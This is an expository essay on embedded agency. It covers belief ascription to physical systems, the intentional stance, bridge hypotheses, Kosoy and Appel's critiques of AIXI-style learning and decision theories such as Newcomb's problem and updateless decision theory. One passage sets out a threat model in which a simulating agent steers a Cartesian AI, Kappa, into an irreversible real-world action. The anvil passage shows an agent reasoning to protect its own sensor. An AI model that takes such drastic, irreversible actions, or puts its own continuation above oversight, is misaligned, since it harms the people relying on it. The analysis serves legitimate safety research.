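With an account of implementation, we can determine which programs the wheeled robot runs, but not whether it believes there is a wall ahead. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that whether a system has beliefs depends partly on how we explain it. When we adopt what he called the *intentional stance*, we predict a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Several researchers have tried to express this idea mathematically. They start from the fact that beliefs should change in a particular way when evidence arrives, which limits the beliefs that a system's physical states could correspond to.

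### Matching physical transitions to Bayesian updates

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, describe a physical system as a machine with internal states and a rule, possibly random, that gives the next state from the present state and an input. An *interpretation map* ψ assigns to each internal state *m* a probability distribution over something hidden from the machine, such as the bias θ of a coin. The interpretation also includes a model φ, which gives the probability φ(*s*|θ) of each input *s* for each value of θ. The interpretation is *consistent* if, whenever the machine can go from state *m* to state *m*′ on input *s*, every θ satisfies

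$$\psi(\theta\mid m)\,\varphi(s\mid\theta)=\Big(\sum_{\theta'}\psi(\theta'\mid m)\,\varphi(s\mid\theta')\Big)\,\psi(\theta\mid m')$$

The sum in brackets is the probability of the input *s* under the belief assigned to state *m*. Dividing both sides by it gives Bayes' rule, so the belief assigned to the new state must be the one a Bayesian would reach from the old belief after learning *s*. If the sum is zero, the input was impossible under the old belief, and the condition allows the machine to go to any state. A more general version lets the hidden variable change over time.

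This condition is similar to the simple mapping account of implementation, with probability distributions in place of computational states. It is stricter in one way, because it covers every state and input, not just those in one run. But it does not restrict where the inputs come from, so a machine's beliefs can be consistent and still be wrong. It also does not distinguish the robot in the corridor from the robot in the orchard, because their internal transitions are identical.

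### One counter, many beliefs

Suppose a device counts the heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. Its state is (*h*, *t*), and another head changes it to (*h*+1, *t*). For any positive numbers *a* and *b*, we can read this state as the *Beta distribution* Beta(*h*+*a*, *t*+*b*) over the coin's bias θ, which is its probability of landing heads. The density of Beta(*p*, *q*) is proportional to θ^(*p*−1) (1−θ)^(*q*−1), and its mean is *p*/(*p*+*q*).

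To test this reading, we update on a head. Bayes' rule multiplies the density by θ, the probability of a head given the bias, and then rescales it. This raises the exponent of θ by one and gives Beta(*h*+1+*a*, *t*+*b*), the distribution we assigned to the device's next state, (*h*+1, *t*). A tail works the same way with 1−θ. Both updates work for any positive *a* and *b*, so every such pair passes the test. In Virgo, Biehl and McGregor's version, the counts start at one and are themselves the two parameters.

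The same counter can also be read as holding beliefs of a different kind. Suppose there are only two possible coins, equally likely at the start, one that lands heads three times in four and one that lands heads one time in four. Each head triples the odds of the first coin and each tail divides them by three, so after *h* heads and *t* tails the odds are 3^(*h*−*t*) to 1. We could also read every state as certainty that the coin is fair. No toss can change this belief, so it satisfies the condition trivially. The same reading would work for any object that receives the tosses, even a paving stone that the coin lands on.

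| Reading of the counter | Belief in state (3, 1) | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| Beta, *a* = *b* = 1 | Beta(4, 2) | 2/3 |
| Beta, *a* = *b* = 10 | Beta(13, 11) | 13/24 |
| One of two biased coins | 9/10 for the coin that favors heads | 7/10 |
| Dogmatic | Certain that the coin is fair | 1/2 |

The condition excludes some readings. If we read the state as Beta(2*h*+1, *t*+1), a head adds two to the first parameter, but Bayes' rule adds only one. Other readings fail because the counter doesn't record the order of the tosses. Suppose an observer is undecided between random tosses and tosses that always alternate, starting with heads. Heads, tails, heads, tails would favor alternation, while heads, heads, tails, tails would refute it. Both sequences leave the counter in state (2, 2), so no map from states to beliefs can give the counter this observer's beliefs.

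This limit does not apply to a device that records every input. The input tape from the discussion of Putnam's argument has a separate state for every history of inputs, so for any prior and any model, we can assign to each state the beliefs a Bayesian would have after that history. The tape therefore has more consistent interpretations than the counter, although few people would say it has more beliefs.

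The condition is also very sensitive to noise. Virgo and colleagues show that if a finite machine can go from any state to any state on any input, even with tiny probabilities, then the only consistent maps assign the same belief to every state. Computer memory is close to being such a machine, because heat or radiation can flip any bit. Taken literally, the condition would mean that a real computer can't have beliefs that change. To avoid this, we have to ignore the rare errors or accept approximate updating, which Virgo and colleagues leave to future work.

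### Actions and goals

A counter that only counts gives us little to go on, so we might look at what a system does. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add actions and goals to the interpretation. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard type of decision problem with a hidden state, actions that may change it, observations that depend on it, and a numerical reward. A machine that produces the output ω(*m*) in state *m* counts as solving such a problem if its beliefs update consistently and

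$$\omega(m)=\pi^{*}(\psi(m))$$

where π* is an optimal policy, which gives a best action for each belief. Biehl and Virgo call a machine together with such an interpretation an agent. They show that such machines exist by building one from a decision problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. Its internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability of one of two hidden states.

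Suppose our counter bets £1 at even odds on each toss, choosing heads if heads are ahead and tails otherwise. These bets exclude the dogmatic reading, because an agent with the same belief in every state would always make the same bet. They also exclude *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, because under that reading the probability of heads in state (2, 1) is only 3/7, but the counter bets on heads. Every reading with *a* = *b* fits the bets, because its probability of heads exceeds 1/2 exactly when heads are ahead.

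A wider choice of bets would rule out more interpretations. In state (3, 1), for example, a bet that pays off on average only if heads has a probability above 0.6 is worth taking if *a* = *b* = 1 but not if *a* = *b* = 10. But this inference assumes we know what the device wants. Under the two-coin model, the original bets can be interpreted in at least two ways. In the first interpretation, the coins start out equally likely, and the device cares equally about every bet. In the second, the coin that favors tails starts out three times as likely, but the device cares three times as much about bets made when the coin favors heads. Both interpretations make it optimal to bet on heads exactly when heads are ahead. Yet in state (3, 1), the coin that favors heads has a probability of 9/10 under the first interpretation and 3/4 under the second. We can't choose between them by examining the inside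 of the device, because, as Biehl and Virgo point out, it never observes the rewards.

Any system can also be described as acting as if it had a goal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) consider only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, not its internal states. They combine an imagined environment with a success event, and call a system optimal if it maximizes the probability that success occurs at least once. Every system is optimal for some such combination, though possibly a trivial one. For example, if success is certain whatever the system does, all behavior is optimal.

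We could require a system to have a goal that its behavior serves better than any other behavior would. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that a system has such a goal if and only if its outputs are not random. A deterministic system qualifies because its goal could be to produce the outputs that it does produce. A vending machine and a chess program both pass this test, and each usually has many suitable goals.

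In McGregor and colleagues' framework, the rule by which a system updates its beliefs also depends partly on how we interpret the system. They show that we can always interpret an optimal system as updating both on its observations and on not having succeeded yet. For example, suppose an archer wants to hit a target at least once but can't see where the arrows land. If an earlier arrow has already hit, the next shot doesn't matter, so the archer can aim as if all the earlier ones had missed. We can also redefine the environment and goal so that ordinary Bayesian updating fits the same behavior.

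### Choosing the shorter description

Dennett recommended the intentional stance when it predicts a system better than physics does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this advice into a calculation. An observer compares two ways to describe a system. A *device* description gives its outputs directly as a function of what came before. An *agent* description gives a goal and predicts that the system will mostly choose the best actions for reaching it. The observer starts with even odds, and Bayes' rule gives

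$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behavior})=\frac{M_g}{M_d+M_g}$$

Here *M_g* is the average probability that the agent descriptions give to the observed outputs, weighted by their prior probabilities, and *M_d* is the same average for the device descriptions. In the idealized version, the prior probabilities come from a simplicity prior, which favors shorter descriptions. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. The network that chose moves for AlphaGo is closer to an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of the network's weights. A thermostat is a borderline case because its two descriptions are similar in length.

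Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four balloons. In this test, a device reacts only to its last move and the square in front of it, while an agent wants to reach a balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were over 200 million to 1 in favor of a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 900 to 1 in favor of an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent. One that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device, which suggests that our wheeled robot would too.

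The result can depend heavily on which descriptions the observer considers. In one test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then went to another. It counted as an agent if the observer allowed goals to change along the way, and as a device otherwise. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

They also point out that the idealized version limits how strongly any behavior can favor agents. A device description can contain a general planning program and a goal, so it never needs to be longer than the agent description by more than the length of the planner. They suggest a prior that also penalizes computing time, but then nearly everything may look like an agent, because agent descriptions are not penalized for their planning. They propose compensating with a handicap for agents, such as doubling the penalty for the length of a goal, but it is unclear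 what would determine the right handicap.

Description length helps even less in determining which beliefs a system has. In the grid tests, the agents already know the map, so the method infers their goals, not their beliefs. For the betting counter, a simplicity prior might assign a higher probability to *a* = *b* = 1 than to *a* = *b* = 10 because 1 is a shorter number. But the two readings predict the same bets, so no evidence could change their relative probability.

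### Does success require a model?

In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, which might suggest that a system needs accurate beliefs to succeed reliably at a task. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the original theorem supports the 1970 claim only for regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. They prove a different theorem that covers all regulators, but only for deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

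Their beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities. Let *x* be the agent's state and *y* the environment's. The observer chooses a *good set G* of pairs (*x*, *y*) that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set *R* inside *G* is one that the agent and environment, once in it, never leave. We then say that an agent in state *x* believes the environment is in one of the states

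$$\psi(x)=\{y:(x,y)\in R\}$$

As before, the beliefs must update consistently. After an action and an observation, the new belief must include every environment state that the old belief and the observation leave possible. It may also include other states, which amounts to forgetting something.

Suppose a room warms by one degree per minute when its heater is on and cools by one degree per minute when it is off. A thermostat switches the heater off at 21 degrees or above, switches it on at 19 or below, and makes no change at 20. The good set is every state in which the room is between 19 and 21 degrees. If the heater is on at 19, the temperature goes to 20, 21, 20 and 19, then repeats. *R* therefore contains "on" with 19 and 20, and "off" with 20 and 21. When the heater is on, we read the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees. A minute later, the room must be at 20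 or 21. If the sensor reads 21, the heater goes off, and the belief we assign to "off" includes 21, as it should.

Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when it has a reading of this kind in which it always believes that its goal is met. The theorem holds because *R* and ψ contain the same information in different forms. *R* keeps every state that can actually follow, so the belief never wrongly excludes one.

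The theorem therefore also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state. Its belief is always the whole of *R*, so the interpretation is trivial. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs would change with each clue. Conant and Ashby concluded that engineers should always begin by building a model, but the new theorem does not support this advice, because a regulator's model may be as trivial as the doorstop's.

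Regulation doesn't determine a unique belief either. If we accept temperatures from 18 to 22 degrees, the same thermostat has a larger set *R*, in which "on" is paired with any temperature from 18 to 21. The smaller *R* still qualifies, so the observer has to choose between them. In an earlier and narrower result, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that the internal models of control theory, which copy the environment's behavior in simplified form, also yield belief interpretations. But the beliefs in these interpretations never depend on what the controller observes, and the result requires the controller to observe the full state of the system it controls.

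### Ascribed and represented beliefs

All these results concern beliefs that an observer ascribes to a system. The good regulator paper says this explicitly, and in it the observer chooses the agent's boundary, its goal and how it is supposed to achieve that goal. The system's real dynamics limit the choice by determining which readings are consistent. Virgo and colleagues suggest some ways to reduce the observer's role, such as ranking the readings numerically or treating survival as an organism's basic goal. A designer's intentions or an organism's evolutionary history could also favor one reading, but the consistency condition doesn't take these facts about the system's origin into account.

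For a system to represent a belief to itself, some part of it would also have to stand for the belief, and other parts would have to use it that way. Suppose a second counter has a register that stores (*h*+1)/(*h*+*t*+2) and a circuit that uses this number to decide how much to bet. In state (3, 1), the register contains 2/3, which is good evidence that the device uses *a* = *b* = 1. The original counter has no such register. But both devices go through the same states as they count, so the consistency condition permits the same readings for both, including *a* = *b* = 10.

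To say that the register contains a probability, we need an account of which program the circuit implements and a theory of what its numbers represent. Interpretation maps provide neither. They can show that a proposed belief doesn't fit a system's dynamics, but if it does fit, that is only weak evidence that the system represents that belief. Theories of ideal agents such as AIXI avoid this problem by defining the agent to have a prior and a rule for updating it.

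## Why does an agent that predicts its observations need a bridge to physics?

AIXI has beliefs by definition, but they are about its next observation, and the laws of physics don't specify which quantities are observations. A Cartesian agent can therefore use physics only through a hypothesis with two parts. One part simulates the world, and the other, a bridge hypothesis, identifies the agent's sensor readings and motors in the simulation.

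AIXI learns this bridge the way it learns everything else, by dropping programs that make wrong predictions, so no engineer has to write it. Some of the programs it considers simulate a world and output the voltage at a certain pin, and others output the light at a certain lens. But the simplicity prior applies to the whole program, so a longer bridge lowers the hypothesis's prior probability.

### The cost of a bridge in bits

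If the physical part of a hypothesis takes *p* bits and the bridge takes *b* bits, the hypothesis has a weight of about

$$2^{-(p+b)}=2^{-p}\times 2^{-b}$$

Much of a bridge's length comes from specifying a location. Picking out one robot in a warehouse of 1,024 identical robots takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Picking out one cubic millimeter in the observable universe takes about 300 bits. The bridge must also specify when the readings start, how often they come and which voltages count as bright. Kosoy and Appel suspect that a bridge takes more bits to specify than the laws of physics, but far fewer than the full state of the universe.

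Suppose two hypotheses share the same physics, but one places the robot's observations at the pin and the other at the lens, and the lens bridge is 20 bits longer. Before any readings arrive, the odds favor the pin by 2²⁰ (about a million) to 1. Each *bit of evidence* for the lens doubles its odds, so 20 bits make the odds even. A reading provides one bit if its probability is 1 under the lens hypothesis and 1/2 under the pin hypothesis. If every reading is like this and ten arrive each second, the odds are even after two seconds.

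But while the wire between them is intact, each reading is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the odds stay at a million to one no matter how long the robot drives around. The difference in length determines how much evidence the agent needs, but the time it takes to get that evidence depends on how often the bridges make different predictions.

### Simple physics or a simple bridge?

Rob Bensinger introduced bridge hypotheses in a series of online posts, building on ideas that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had posted on Facebook. The first post, *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013), describes an agent, Cai, that sees four patches of colour at a time, each cyan, yellow or magenta, and has to predict the next four. Cai supposes that it is the central tile of a three-by-three grid whose tiles are white, black or gray. The patches would then show the tiles to its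 south, west, north and east.

After two views in which the northern patch is yellow, the third view has a cyan patch there. Under hypothesis A, each colour always stands for the same shade, with yellow for white and cyan for black. The northern tile must then have turned black, so A needs several extra physical rules about when tiles turn black and when they change back. Under hypothesis B, the only physical rule is that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades. That rule can't produce a new black tile, so B adds an exception to the bridge, that a grey tile looks cyan if it is to the north. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, but they predict different colours for the next view.

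A has the simpler bridge, but B has the simpler physics. Bensinger argues that a good learner must consider both kinds of complexity. If complex bridges carried no penalty, Cai could believe the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complicated experience. If bridges have to be trivial, Cai will conclude the world is made of objects shaped like its own experiences.

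AIXI doesn't need a rule for weighing the complexity of physical hypotheses against that of bridge hypotheses, because it counts the bits of the whole program. An agent that stores its bridges separately does need such a rule, and *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (Bensinger, 2014) warns that we might penalize one kind of hypothesis too heavily relative to the other. Another worry is that a scheme suited to one kind of brain could fail after someone extends that brain's visual cortex onto new hardware.

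Designers could instead give the agent a fixed bridge that no evidence can change. The agent would have much less to learn, but the designers would have to be right about the hardware, and the hardware would have to stay the same. If someone crosses the motor leads of a robot with a fixed bridge, the robot will go on believing that "left" turns it left, and will have to invent strange physics to explain where it ends up.

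### The anvil

A bridge like Cai's connects the agent to the world through a few narrow channels. *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) argues that this is the wrong structure for a physical agent's beliefs. The post models an agent and its environment as two Turing machines, which are abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Everything the agent, Alice, writes on her output tape appears on the input tape of the environment, Everett, and vice versa.

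Suppose Alice gives equal weight to four hypotheses: Everett always writes 0, always writes 1, copies her last symbol, or writes its opposite. She writes 1 and receives 1. This rules out the first and last hypotheses, and the other two rise to 1/2 each. We could add every possible program for Everett to her list, but none would let Everett change what is on Alice's work tape. A real computer's surroundings can change its internal state directly, not just through its inputs, as when a volcano destroys a robot.

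In Bensinger's example, an anvil is about to fall on Cai. A Cartesian Cai might expect its sequence of colours to continue afterwards. Suppose instead that Cai believes its left side holds its sensor and its right side holds its motor, and that it wants to turn tiles gray. It can work out that without the sensor its actions would no longer depend on where the white tiles are, so fewer tiles would end up gray. It would therefore protect the sensor, even if its programmers had never thought of anvils. Bensinger calls the project of replacing Cartesian learning with this kind of learning *naturalized induction*.

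A commenter on the post, V_V, objected that a Cartesian agent can represent its own destruction well enough, as a state of the world in which it can never again obtain reward. This seems correct, though incomplete. One possible program for Everett ignores everything Alice writes after the anvil falls. The mathematics of universal prediction also allows for an ending. Wyeth and Hutter explain that the probabilities such a predictor gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, because the interaction may stop. If "bright" gets 0.6 and "dark" gets 0.3, the missing 0.1 can represent the probability that there is no further reading.

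In reply, Bensinger conceded that indirect solutions might work, but said that an agent needs to know what its computations physically depend on, not only when they will end. Memory illustrates this more clearly than death, because AIXI drops every program that fails to reproduce its recorded history and so has no hypothesis under which someone has tampered with the record. AIXI can represent the end of its readings, but its past contains no example of it. It would have to generalize from other machines that anvils have crushed, which requires a bridge linking its own readings to a machine like those.

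### Turning the problem into mathematics

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tries to state the problem precisely. He starts from the standard Cartesian problem, posed by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in 1964, in which an agent sees one bit at a time and has to predict the next. To make this precise, we have to choose a set of possible environments, a way to score the agent in each, and a weight for each. Solomonoff used the set of all Turing machines as the environments, based the score on the probability the agent gave to each bit that came up, and took the weights from a simplicity prior.

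None of the three choices carries over to an agent inside its environment. Most Turing machines don't contain the agent, so it would be strange to test the agent on all of them, but selecting the ones that do requires explaining what it means for a machine to contain an agent, which is again the question of implementation. The score is also unclear, because an embedded agent can build new sensors or rearrange its surroundings until they are easier to predict. And the simplicity prior would have to apply to possible realities rather than to programs that output observations.

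Soares also shows that limiting the agent's computing power doesn't enable it to consider worlds that contain it. Consider a predictor that examines only programs below a certain length that take at most *t* steps between observations. Running many such programs takes the predictor more than *t* steps between observations. Any world that contains the predictor has to compute it, so that world also takes more than *t* steps. The predictor has therefore excluded all such worlds and gives zero probability to its own existence. An embedded agent must instead hold beliefs about worlds it can't simulate, including probabilities for the results of computations it hasn't run.

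A bridge that covers only the camera and the motors can also miss effects that matter. In Soares's *Heating Up game*, a box contains ten prizes. An agent can easily take one prize, or it can take all ten by cracking the box, which requires an extremely long calculation. The box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The agent's reward is the number of prizes it gets. In Hutter's framework, the environment receives only the agent's action, so the reward can't depend on how hot the processor became while the agent was choosing that action.

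An agent also needs a bridge if its goal is about physical things. Soares imagines an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Even if the agent has found a program that predicts its observations perfectly, someone or something still has to identify what in that program represents carbon atoms. If the program simulates quantum fields, it may contain nothing that exactly matches an atom.

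### Does the cost of the bridge matter?

The first of Kosoy and Appel's four complaints about Cartesian learning is that it is slow. Specifying a bridge to a random clump of dust takes about as many bits as specifying a bridge to a robot's computer. An agent with a simplicity prior therefore starts out thinking it is as likely to be the dust as the robot, and it needs data to rule out each such clump.

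Kosoy and Appel also give a good reply, based on a limit on how many errors Solomonoff's method can make. Suppose the true program is *n* bits long and predicts every bit correctly. The method averages over all programs, including this one, so it never gives the actual sequence a total probability below 2⁻ⁿ. Each time it gives the next actual bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the sequence's total probability at least halves, so it can make at most *n* such errors. A 300-bit bridge therefore adds at most 300 errors over the agent's whole life, equivalent to half a minute of readings for a robot that takes ten a second.

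They answer that a limit on prediction errors doesn't limit the time it takes to learn to act well. In one of their examples, an agent has to enter a password and receives a reward only if it is correct. A predictor that always expects failure makes just one error, on the attempt that succeeds. But if the password is 20 bits long, an agent that tries the possibilities in turn needs about 524,000 attempts on average, and each extra bit doubles that number.

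Even in easier problems, the time needed can grow faster than the length of the description. For one standard method of choosing among options with unknown payoffs, Kosoy and Appel cite a bound on this time that grows with the square of the agent's initial uncertainty in bits. More hypotheses also take more computing, and even rare errors may be very harmful.

The password example shows that 20 bits can matter a lot, but most bridges are easier to learn than a password. A robot with its motor leads reversed finds out on its first turn, and a wrong guess about where its camera is usually fails within seconds. The reply that errors are bounded is therefore convincing for prediction and for bridges that give quick feedback, but not for bridges that make the same predictions until a rare and important moment. When Kosoy and Appel published their alternative in 2021, they had not proved that it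 learns any faster.

### The towel over the camera

The second complaint is that Cartesian agents give too much weight to events that are simple from their own point of view. Kosoy's example in her interview with Filan is a towel that lands on an AI's camera and turns every pixel black. The AI might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until every pixel is black, after which the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes. If the camera has never been completely dark before, no past reading counts against this hypothesis.

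A physicist would find the hypothesis absurd, because a towel and a camera have no special place in the laws of nature. To write the exception in physical terms, we would have to describe that camera and its location, which might take hundreds of bits. But in the Cartesian program, the bridge already specifies where the camera is, so the exception only has to specify an all-black reading. If the exception adds 15 bits, the hypothesis starts with 1/32,768 of the weight of ordinary physics.

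That is too small to cause much doubt alone. But there are many such exceptions, since anything could change when the camera goes dark, and their weights add up. Kosoy and Appel conclude that an agent like AIXI would be very uncertain about what happens after such an event. The amount of uncertainty depends on how briefly the agent's language can state the exceptions. Once a towel has covered the camera and physics has stayed the same, the agent can rule out every exception that predicted an immediate visible change, but this doesn't help if it has already done something drastic to avoid the towel.

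### Where the agent came from

The third complaint is that Cartesian agents can't reason about their own origins. When a theory explains why we exist, as evolution does, we count this in its favor, and we can then use the theory to predict, for example, that bacteria will become resistant to overused antibiotics. A Cartesian agent takes its existence for granted, so it has nothing to explain. Kosoy told Filan that the Cartesian framework doesn't define events before the agent existed.

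This seems too strong. A program that simulates the universe from its beginning and then reports the voltage at one pin does contain the agent's past, and the agent might adopt that program because it predicts what fossils look like. But AIXI can't treat its own existence as evidence. Suppose two theories predict all of a robot's readings equally well, but under one the factory that built the robot would almost certainly never have existed. We would want the robot to prefer the other theory. AIXI compares only program lengths and predicted readings, so it will be indifferent unless the unlikely factory makes that theory's program longer.

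### Simulations with cheaper bridges

The fourth complaint depends most directly on the length of the bridge. Kosoy and Appel imagine a very capable Cartesian AI, Kappa, and a second agent, Mu, in a hypothetical universe. Mu wants to influence our universe, so it simulates Kappa's surroundings and displays the results somewhere easy to describe, such as the exact center of its own universe. Kappa can't tell from its readings whether they come from a real camera or from Mu's display.

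Suppose the two universes have equally simple laws, but the bridge to the camera takes 300 bits and the bridge to the display takes 250. The simulation hypothesis then starts with 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times the weight of the hypothesis that Kappa is in the real universe. Readings can't change these odds as long as the simulation is accurate, so Kappa would be almost certain that it was in the simulation, and would expect whatever Mu's plans implied for the next reading. At a critical moment, Mu could make the simulation depart from reality and reward Kappa for some irreversible action. The real Kappa, expecting the reward, would take that action in our universe.

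Mu doesn't have to exist for this to work, because Kappa only has to consider the program that describes it. But Kappa does have to work out what Mu wants in some detail, as Kosoy and Appel acknowledge. The program also has to lead to a simulation of Kappa and not of some other agent. If it takes more than 50 extra bits to single out Kappa from everything Mu might simulate, the advantage disappears. Nobody can currently calculate these lengths, so it is hard to say whether the problem would arise for a real learner, but a simplicity prior alone doesn't guarantee that it won't.

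In Kosoy and Appel's own theory, the hypotheses contain no bridge, so Mu would have no shorter one to offer.

### Finding the agent by its behavior

Any agent that tries to find itself in a physical world needs a test for whether it has succeeded, and its choices can depend heavily on that test. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld gives an example with two equally likely worlds, each containing an agent in a room with a button. Pressing the button creates 1 unit of value in the first world and destroys 50 units in the second. You know that the agent in the first world runs your program and that the agent in the second is similar to you.

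If the second agent also counts as you, you might be in either world, and pressing is worth (1 − 50)/2 = −24.5 on average. If it doesn't count, nobody in the second world could be having your observations, so you can rule that world out, and pressing is worth 1.

Oesterheld doubts that there is an objective fact about which algorithm a physical process implements. The basic idea of his behaviorist proposal, which Treutlein (2017) linked to in *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges*, is that a process implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. On this view, the internal circuitry is irrelevant, so a robot built from relays and one built from transistors would count as the same agent if they always moved alike.

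Oesterheld himself raised two difficulties for this idea. First, merge sort and insertion sort would count as the same program because they turn any list into the same sorted list, even though minds that worked in these two ways might have different experiences. Second, the correlation between two variables is described by a table of probabilities, which doesn't give a single number for how far a process implements a program. We could require perfect correlation instead, but then a robot whose memory fails once in a million steps would never locate itself in a physical description of the world.

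The first difficulty matters less for prediction and choice than for consciousness, because a robot can predict where it will be next without considering how its duplicate feels. A more basic limitation is that the proposal assumes part of the bridge. Before we can compare a process's results with the program's output, we have to decide which physical events count as results and which of those results mean "turn".

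### Universal agents that predict themselves

The universal agents that predict their own actions still take the symbols for observations and actions as given. Wyeth and Hutter's *joint AIXI* treats its own past actions as evidence. Suppose two hypotheses predict the robot's readings equally well, but one gave each of its last ten actions a probability of 1/2 and the other gave each a probability of 1/4. Joint AIXI multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. AIXI's odds would not change, because its hypotheses don't predict actions.

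A physical hypothesis that includes the robot's circuit predicts its actions as well as its readings, which could help offset the bits needed to specify a bridge. With three possible actions, predicting one with certainty instead of guessing saves log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6, so 13 correct predictions would make up for 20 bits used to locate the circuit. This calculation works for the wheeled robot because it follows a simple program, but not for joint AIXI, whose actions are too hard to compute for any of its own hypotheses to reproduce them all.

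The rescaling that lets joint AIXI predict deterministic environments correctly only partly answers Bensinger. If the environment's program includes a bridge, the agent learns to predict as if it knew the bridge. But Wyeth and Hutter's theorem covers only environments that send percepts forever, which excludes any where an anvil can destroy the agent and end its percepts.

An agent can have correct hypotheses about itself only if its hypotheses are as powerful as it is. The same problem affects its beliefs about other agents. Meulemans and colleagues point out that if an AIXI's environment contains a second AIXI, the environment becomes uncomputable, and the first AIXI has no correct hypothesis about it. In 2015, MIRI researchers proposed a solution that gives both the agent and the programs it considers access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs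 that may consult the oracle themselves. It answers at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a computer can approximate such an oracle with answers that eventually settle. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how it would handle self-improvement.

A related agent, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy but treats the policy and the environment as independent. This keeps part of the Cartesian boundary, because learning that the robot's surroundings obey certain laws gives the agent no information about its own circuit.

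Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in 2012, with a model in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. The agent has no input or output symbols of its own, so there is no bridge to assume. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Soares objects more specifically that the model requires the designers to supply a distribution over universes that already expresses their beliefs about the environment, when the original question was how an agent should arrive at such a distribution.

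## Which physical events does a decision control?

A bridge hypothesis usually ties an agent's action to one place in the world, such as a particular robot's motor leads. That is enough to predict where the robot will go but may not be enough to choose well, because other physical processes can depend on the same program. A second robot may run it, or an engineer may have run it on a laptop last week to predict what the robot would do today. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should choose as if it controlled those events too.

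### Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known case, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. In the version discussed in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

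*Causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best expected effects. The agent's choice can't change what is in the opaque box, so taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more whether it is full or empty. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that would be the best news. If she takes only the opaque box, it is probably full, and her expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, compared with $11,000 if she takes both.

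In the *twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, an agent and her psychological twin, who reason the same way, sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 units of value, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the twin cooperates with probability *q*. An agent who treats *q* as fixed expects 3*q* from cooperating and 1 + 4*q* from defecting, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this is a version of Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place.

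Evidential decision theory does well in both cases, but it treats all correlations alike. In the *cosmic ray problem*, an agent who follows the theory can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 medical check-up. If she is nearly certain that she takes the $1, taking the $100 would be strong evidence that a ray has hit her, so she takes the $1. In the older *smoking lesion* problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Smoking is evidence of the lesion but doesn't cause it, so causal decision theorists see no reason to give it up.

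Yudkowsky and Soares want a decision theory on which the twin's action and the predictor's prediction depend on the agent's choice, but the cosmic ray and the lesion don't.

### Choosing what a program returns

In Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent chooses a program's output rather than a physical act. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, imagines an agent that knows its own source code S, receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output string Y. The agent considers a list of programs that may make up its world. For each possible Y, it estimates how those programs would run if S returned Y on input X, then returns the Y with the highest expected utility. Dai leaves the estimates to an unspecified "mathematical intuition". The theory is called updateless because the agent doesn't first use X to rule out worlds.

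A later version chooses a whole policy before looking at X. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a policy *f* as

$$EU(f)=\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

Here *E* is a possible history of the world programs, *U*(*E*) is its utility, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the agent follows *f*. To see why the change matters, suppose two robots with the same program, labelled 1 and 2, meet in a corridor and must pass on different sides. If each considers only what the program should return for its own label, north and south look equally good, and both may go north. Two of the four possible policies send the robots to different sides, and a program that picks one of those two by a fixed rule gets both robots through.

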